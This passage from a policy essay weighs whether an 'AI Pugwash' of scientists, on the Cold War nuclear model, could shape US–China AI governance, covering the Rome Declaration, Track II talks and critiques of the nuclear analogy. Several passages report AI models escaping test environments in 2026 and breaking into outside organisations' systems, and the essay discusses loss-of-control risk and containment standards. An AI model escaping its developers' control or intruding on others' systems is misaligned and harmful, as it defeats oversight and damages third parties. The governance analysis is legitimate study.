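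The much larger Nobel laureates' assembly opened at Castel Gandolfo the next day. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the group behind the Chicago assembly as its initiators. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The assembly therefore included people from the American companies missing from the IDAIS lists, but they were a small part of a crowd of laureates, clergy and peace campaigners.

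As the press release's title suggests, the assembly was mainly concerned with nuclear weapons, and with AI mostly where it made them more dangerous. The longest of the Rome Declaration's six sections, "Humanity at the Threshold", deals with nuclear disarmament. It calls for negotiations to eliminate the weapons, for lower alert levels and for more time to make decisions, all demands familiar from the peace movements of the 1980s. On AI and nuclear weapons, the declaration says that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch, and it asks nuclear states to check how an AI system might manipulate their forces or take control of them.

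The text's proposals on AI alone are more mixed. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models break them. It also wants a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, which goes well beyond the focus on military uses that the Pugwash consultation had favoured three days earlier. Its position on self-improvement is more permissive than the Beijing red lines, which require people to approve the process and take part in it. The Assembly asks only that people be able to monitor and halt it.

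Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling its pace. Clarke calls the request vague and does not suggest that the assembly prompted it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* credits the laureates with creating political momentum but says the declaration's significance depends on what governments and companies do next.

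Scientists have also organised without any nuclear connection. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 of them responded to that year's incidents, in which AI models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing such models and to record failures. This request is narrower than anything in the Rome Declaration, and it would be easier to tell whether governments had met it.

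### The quieter talks

Several US–China dialogues attract less attention than IDAIS because they are closer to ordinary Track II diplomacy, and most of their participants are former officials and policy experts. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University run one on AI and national security. Another, on the digital economy, held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes off-the-record discussions of semiconductors and other subjects among former officials, academics and people from industry. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, noted that such dialogues had multiplied since 2023. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed two of the IDAIS statements,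 so some of the same people take part in more than one of these efforts.

In late April 2026 a group from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing on its own initiative, asking whether the United States and China had common ground on AI systems escaping human control. The group concluded that the two countries did.

Governments have also set up their own scientific channels. Singapore has organised two exchanges on AI safety research, the second in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Huawei and Fudan University. Governments also established the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

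### Have the scientists influenced the official talks?

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to open official talks on AI, and in September they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Scientists had been asking for such talks and such a system, but no published document or testimony shows that IDAIS or any other scientists' dialogue caused either step.

The strongest claim for IDAIS's influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of its four founders, who said at the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used its statements as a source for their policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but also has reason to think well of the project. The announcement that reports the remark doesn't name any regulation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency,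 similarly says that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "have informed" official negotiations, but the passage doesn't say which ones or how.

Incident notification resembles the incident reporting that the Venice signatories had proposed two years before, but the resemblance doesn't prove influence, any more than it did in Pugwash's newsletter of 1964. Incident reporting is an obvious idea. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* points out that aviation, nuclear power and public health already have it, and recommends that companies report serious AI incidents within about 72 hours. The two governments also had a new reason to want it. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and got into outside systems, and an incident like that could look like an attack if it crossed a border.

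The timing of the spring talks does not help the scientists' case either. While the American think-tank group was still in China, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Treasury Secretary was already part of a standing administration effort to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems, and that AI would be on the agenda of the May summit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* welcomes this as a sign that Washington was moving in the same direction, but does not claim credit for it.

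The most interesting circumstantial evidence comes from China. Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai contained his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Senior Chinese officials had heard about that risk directly from the IDAIS scientists in 2024 and 2025. Evangelista found the same pattern in the missile defence debate, where scientists briefed people near the top and the leader later used their argument. As in that case, the link between the briefings and the speech is missing, because nobody outside the leadership knows who put the phrase into the speech. Chinese officials could have picked up the idea from their own companies, the International AI Safety Report or the news. DigiChina adds that Xi may not mean what Western safety researchers mean by losing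 control. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggests a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power.

Influence of this kind may take years to become known, as it did with Pugwash, and IDAIS is only three years old. For now, official talks are limited, and governments' priorities differ from the scientists'. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before an international meeting on AI governance that summer, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to press for global safeguards against loss of control, and warned that Britain would need the support of both Washington and Beijing.

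## Objections to the nuclear parallel, and the replies

Most critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons were responding to proposals for an international inspection agency, not to calls for an AI Pugwash. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, each proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. The critics replied that inspectors would have very little to check in the case of AI. They are largely right, but scientists can meet without inspectors. The objections about companies, money and the lack of a disaster are harder for supporters of an AI Pugwash to answer.

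### Software is harder to control than uranium

Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that these materials have measurable signatures, so inspectors can find tiny traces and expose a secret programme. AI, by contrast, is essentially software, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it.

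Nuclear technology also has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, so the United States can offer it fuel on condition that it does neither. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) finds no such line in AI. A system that helps scientists make new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Developers add safeguards, but people can remove them cheaply by training the model a little further.

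Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works because its members control something nobody else can get without them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, since one Taiwanese company dominates production and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly moved Nvidia's best chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Horowitz and Kahn add that even one crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI brings its advantages gradually. An AI treaty therefore has no obvious threshold to guard, unless superintelligence turns out to be one, and they call that concept "ambiguous and unproven".

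Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University accepts most of these differences but thinks the critics conclude too much from them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that writers often use the analogy in ways that do not require the two technologies to be very alike. Some borrow concepts, as when one group adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no country rushes to build superintelligence because its rivals could attack the computers it would need.

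Some writers look to the nuclear period for mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body sole control of dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a scheme to preserve the American lead. These writers conclude that rivals will not sign an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Others use the same period to show that radical ideas can get a hearing. They argue that since American officials once proposed handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, a similar proposal for computing power is at least worth discussing.

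Hatz's count of 43 works is weak evidence that the nuclear parallel is useful, because Hatz included only works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and a scholar who thought the case useless would probably not have written one. A radical idea also gains little support from the fact that statesmen once took it seriously, since they failed to agree on it. But Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful without supplying a template. The calls for an AI Pugwash need only a modest comparison, because they borrow a way for scientists to talk, which doesn't depend on whether the subject is uranium or software.

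The critics leave room for this. Afina and Lewis want an international body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to gather evidence for governments to discuss. Klyman and Piliero recommend dialogue between the United States and China, and agreements about behaviour where nobody can contain the technology. Their best example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. It also requires each side to warn the other of such manoeuvres in advance. Klyman and Piliero suggested a similar rule for dangerous AI incidents two years before the American and Chinese governments discussed one. Hatz reports that researchers who doubt that formal verification can work for AI turn instead to norms, openness and communities of experts.

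The difficulty of verification still limits what the talks could produce. Much more of what an AI Pugwash would discuss is hard to check from outside, as were the underground tests that the negotiators left out of the 1963 treaty. In one study in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues more hopefully that verification might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and engineers developed the methods in time. Scientists from both sides could work on that research, but it does not yet give diplomats an agreement to sign.

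Sharing safety technology may also be harder than it sounds. Klyman and Piliero hope for an AI version of the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons that they say the Americans shared with the Soviet Union. Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarises, suggests that for complex technologies such sharing requires close technical work and a great deal of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The inner workings of an AI model are harder to describe to a rival than a simple lock.

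Scientists could also help the major powers form a shared idea of stability, which needs no inspectors. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI before they share an idea of what stability would mean. Pugwash probably did its best work spreading an idea of that kind, in the argument over missile defence.

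### Companies control the technology

Cold War physicists had few people to persuade, because governments owned the weapons. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A scientist who persuaded a president today would still need to persuade the people at companies who decide what to train and when to release it.

On 25 May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican in response to Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Pope had written that private companies now drive the technology and have more resources than many governments. Oliver Meier, in the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), compares the occasion with the efforts of Robert Oppenheimer and other Manhattan Project scientists to restrain the weapon they had built, and thinks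 Olah wasted it. Olah said that money, geopolitics, ambition and pride sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside those incentives should insist on it. He offered no mechanism for sharing AI's benefits around the world, and in Meier's account he said nothing about how AI companies would address the risks to peace. Meier concludes that companies will not restrain themselves and that governments must restrain them.

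A seven-minute speech is thin evidence about an industry, and Meier admits that Olah had little time. Meier also mentions that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its principles on human control in warfare, which suggests that a company can sometimes resist pressure, although he adds that Anthropic still supported the American war against Iran. His conclusion doesn't depend on the speech, though. Olah's own remarks about incentives support it, because if incentives pull even well-meaning people off course, relying on voluntary promises is unwise.

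This counts against Chehadé's 2024 plan, in which scientists would write the rules and companies would adopt them voluntarily. It fits the original Pugwash model much better. If governments must impose the rules, they are again the audience scientists need to reach, and Meier's argument becomes a reason for scientists to build relationships with officials.

Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could take charge of AI under a rule like the one in the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a country responsible for what its companies do in space. If a company built a catastrophic AI system, the country where it was built would be responsible, so that country's government would have a reason to supervise the company beforehand. The United States and China have most of the world's computing power, so a rule that only those two accepted would cover a good deal of the industry. But it would do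 little about the many models that anyone can download. Each government might also be lenient with companies that it expects to keep it ahead of the other.

Several existing efforts, including IDAIS and the Castel Gandolfo assembly, already include people from companies. An AI Pugwash would need such people mainly for what they know, because nobody can work out from general principles what an unreleased AI model can do. In the 1960s, by contrast, a physicist with no secret information could work out a good deal about how an attacker might fool a missile defence.

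Researchers inside companies also have some power. The Manhattan Project continued after Rotblat left, but the protest by Google's employees helped to end a Pentagon contract. That protest affected only one contract at one company, however, and a researcher who persuades an employer to slow down must also worry that a competitor will not. Only governments can bind all the competitors at once.

Officials could dismiss even physicists, if they worked outside government, for not knowing the secrets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin* recalls that having Richard Garwin as a co-author protected its experts from such dismissal, because he had access to all the classified information. An AI Pugwash would want people with Garwin's kind of access, but they usually have employers, which raises the question of whose interests they serve.

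### Scientists with something to gain

The historian Benjamin Wilson thinks many Cold War insiders served the arms industry while claiming to restrain it. His book *Strange Stability* (2025) is about the American scientists and strategists who advised the government and created the field of arms control. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that they represented powerful institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, and that those institutions' interests shaped their advice.

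Their central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first, even in a crisis. To achieve it, each side puts its missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. Wilson says that American strategists talked about protecting these weapons before they had the theory, and that they later applied it inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. They always argued for more research to make better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and destabilising, because the first country to rearm would gain a big advantage. Wilson remarks that this argument was very convenient for organisations that developed weapons.

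The charge bears on Pugwash's best claim to influence, because American participants argued against missile defence to their Soviet colleagues on grounds of stability. In *Strange Stability*, an essay about the book, Matias (2026) quotes Wilson's name for the scientists' position, the "doctrine of development without deployment". The ABM Treaty fits that description fairly well, because it tightly limited the building of missile defences while both countries went on researching them.

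Wilson's most disputed example concerns a March 1968 article in *Scientific American* by Garwin and another physicist, Hans Bethe. It described the weaknesses of the missile defence system that the United States was planning, and it became a model for later scientists who wanted to challenge the Pentagon. As Matias retells Wilson's account, their first draft supported the system and the magazine's editors pushed them into opposing it. By the same account, both men were also earning money from weapons makers at the time, which the scientists who took them as a model did not know.

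Wilson made the case again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026, and it caused an uproar. The Bulletin's *Hans Bethe* page lists four replies, including one from Garwin's son and one from Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked with both men. In the fourth, *Responsibility in scholarship*, fellow historian Barton Bernstein (2026) asks what evidence there is that Garwin, an IBM employee, consulted for any outside defence contractor after 1952, and thinks there is very likely none. He also cites a letter that Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969 opposing the Nixon administration's missile defence plan. In it Garwin stated plainly that he had contributed to the concepts behind the system, which he would not have done if he were hiding his defence work.

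Bernstein also finds Wilson careless with documents. In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be" valid arguments about a missile defence system, and Wilson reported that there "were". Wilson also quoted a 1965 report by a panel of advisers but left out an early passage warning that deployment might leave the United States worse off in the long run. These criticisms are fair, and they weaken the claim that two men said one thing in private and the opposite in public.

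They do not answer the whole charge. Bernstein doesn't deny that Bethe had financial ties to defence contractors, and objects only to the assumption that they shaped Bethe's views. He also thinks the 1968 article may have left its authors room to support a small missile defence, so they may never have been the outright opponents that admirers remember. Other historians cannot easily settle the matter, because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on security grounds.

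Garwin, at least, publicly attacked two of Nixon's favoured projects, missile defence and a supersonic airliner, which is not how someone protecting a position behaves. In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel says this was probably a large part of why Nixon abolished the president's science advisory committee in 1973. Von Hippel was sympathetic to Garwin, but the public criticism is on record. Not all Cold War scientists dismissed disarmament, either. In Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), three physicists give a first-hand account of efforts towards it in the 1980s and 1990s.

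Wilson guesses that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential scientific insiders. Matias, who favours independent testing of AI, thinks that words like "safety" and "alignment" may do for AI companies what "stability" did for weapons makers, because whoever defines them can steer policy. He wonders whether well-funded scientists who warn of future catastrophe are trying to build something like a new military-industrial complex, with secure jobs for themselves. He acknowledges that independent evaluators like him are also asking for money.

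The proposals from the IDAIS meetings give this suspicion some support. Spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, as called for in the Ditchley statement, would bring much more money to the signatories' own field, and so would the verification research proposed in Venice. But other demands, such as shutting down any system that crosses a red line, would badly hurt AI companies. The Beijing red line on self-improvement also restricts how companies develop AI, not only what they release.

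A scientist with a financial interest can still be right, and the physics of missile defence did not depend on who was paying Bethe. But money can also influence which options people consider realistic, which is a harder problem. Wilson's arms controllers ruled out disarmament early on, and a reader of their later proposals would not have noticed its absence. The equivalent for AI might be a long halt to development, which people who build AI for a living are unlikely to be the first to suggest.

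Gardels was unwise to rest the case for an AI Pugwash on "disinterested scientists". The original Pugwash also had few of them, and its Soviet delegates owed their influence to their ties with the government. An AI version could manage with participants who had financial interests in the industry if they disclosed their salaries, shares and grants, and if some other participants took no industry money.

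### No Hiroshima

Physicists at Pugwash disagreed about almost every policy but agreed on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, whereas AI experts still disagree about the danger itself. One difference Klyman and Piliero list between the two technologies is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", and they describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Several works in Hatz's review make the same point. Without a disaster that everyone has seen, AI scientists have to ask governments to give up something valuable based on a forecast.

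Many people who know the subject have not accepted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of such a risk, and that the fear of one was drawing attention away from harm to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn were still unsure whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real danger or a hypothetical one. Matias wrote in August 2026 that experts gain influence by directing attention to speculative harms and away from harms people can see for themselves.

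The evidence has changed considerably since 2023. AI systems escaped from test environments in 2026, so a system slipping out of its developer's control is no longer merely hypothetical. These incidents were much smaller than the catastrophe that the IDAIS scientists fear, however. Experts could read them as early signs of a problem that will grow with the systems' abilities, or as familiar security failures that better test environments would prevent. Experts with either view could sign the 420 scientists' request for containment standards.

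Chinese officials have also begun to talk about the danger more openly. In November, four months after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the loss of control over AI. The party would not give the topic space there if it considered the danger a Western fantasy. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and governments in general were still putting AI capacity ahead of safety in the summer of Xi's speech.

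The history of nuclear weapons is less discouraging than the objection implies, because Hiroshima did not lead to agreement. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years, and the superpowers then built thousands of weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 the bomb did lead powerful people to seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The physicist Niels Bohr was urging Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control before anyone had used the bomb. A disaster may make leaders listen for a while, but they will still need proposals, so it helps if scientists have worked some out beforehand.

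The founders of Pugwash were themselves responding to a weapon that nobody had used in war, the hydrogen bomb, but its tests left little room for argument about its power. AI scientists have no result that is nearly as clear. An AI Pugwash would first have to find out which evidence would persuade the sceptics in each country, and then design the tests together. It took years of conversation to change some Soviet minds about missile defence, and AI researchers may have less time, since companies release more capable models every few months.
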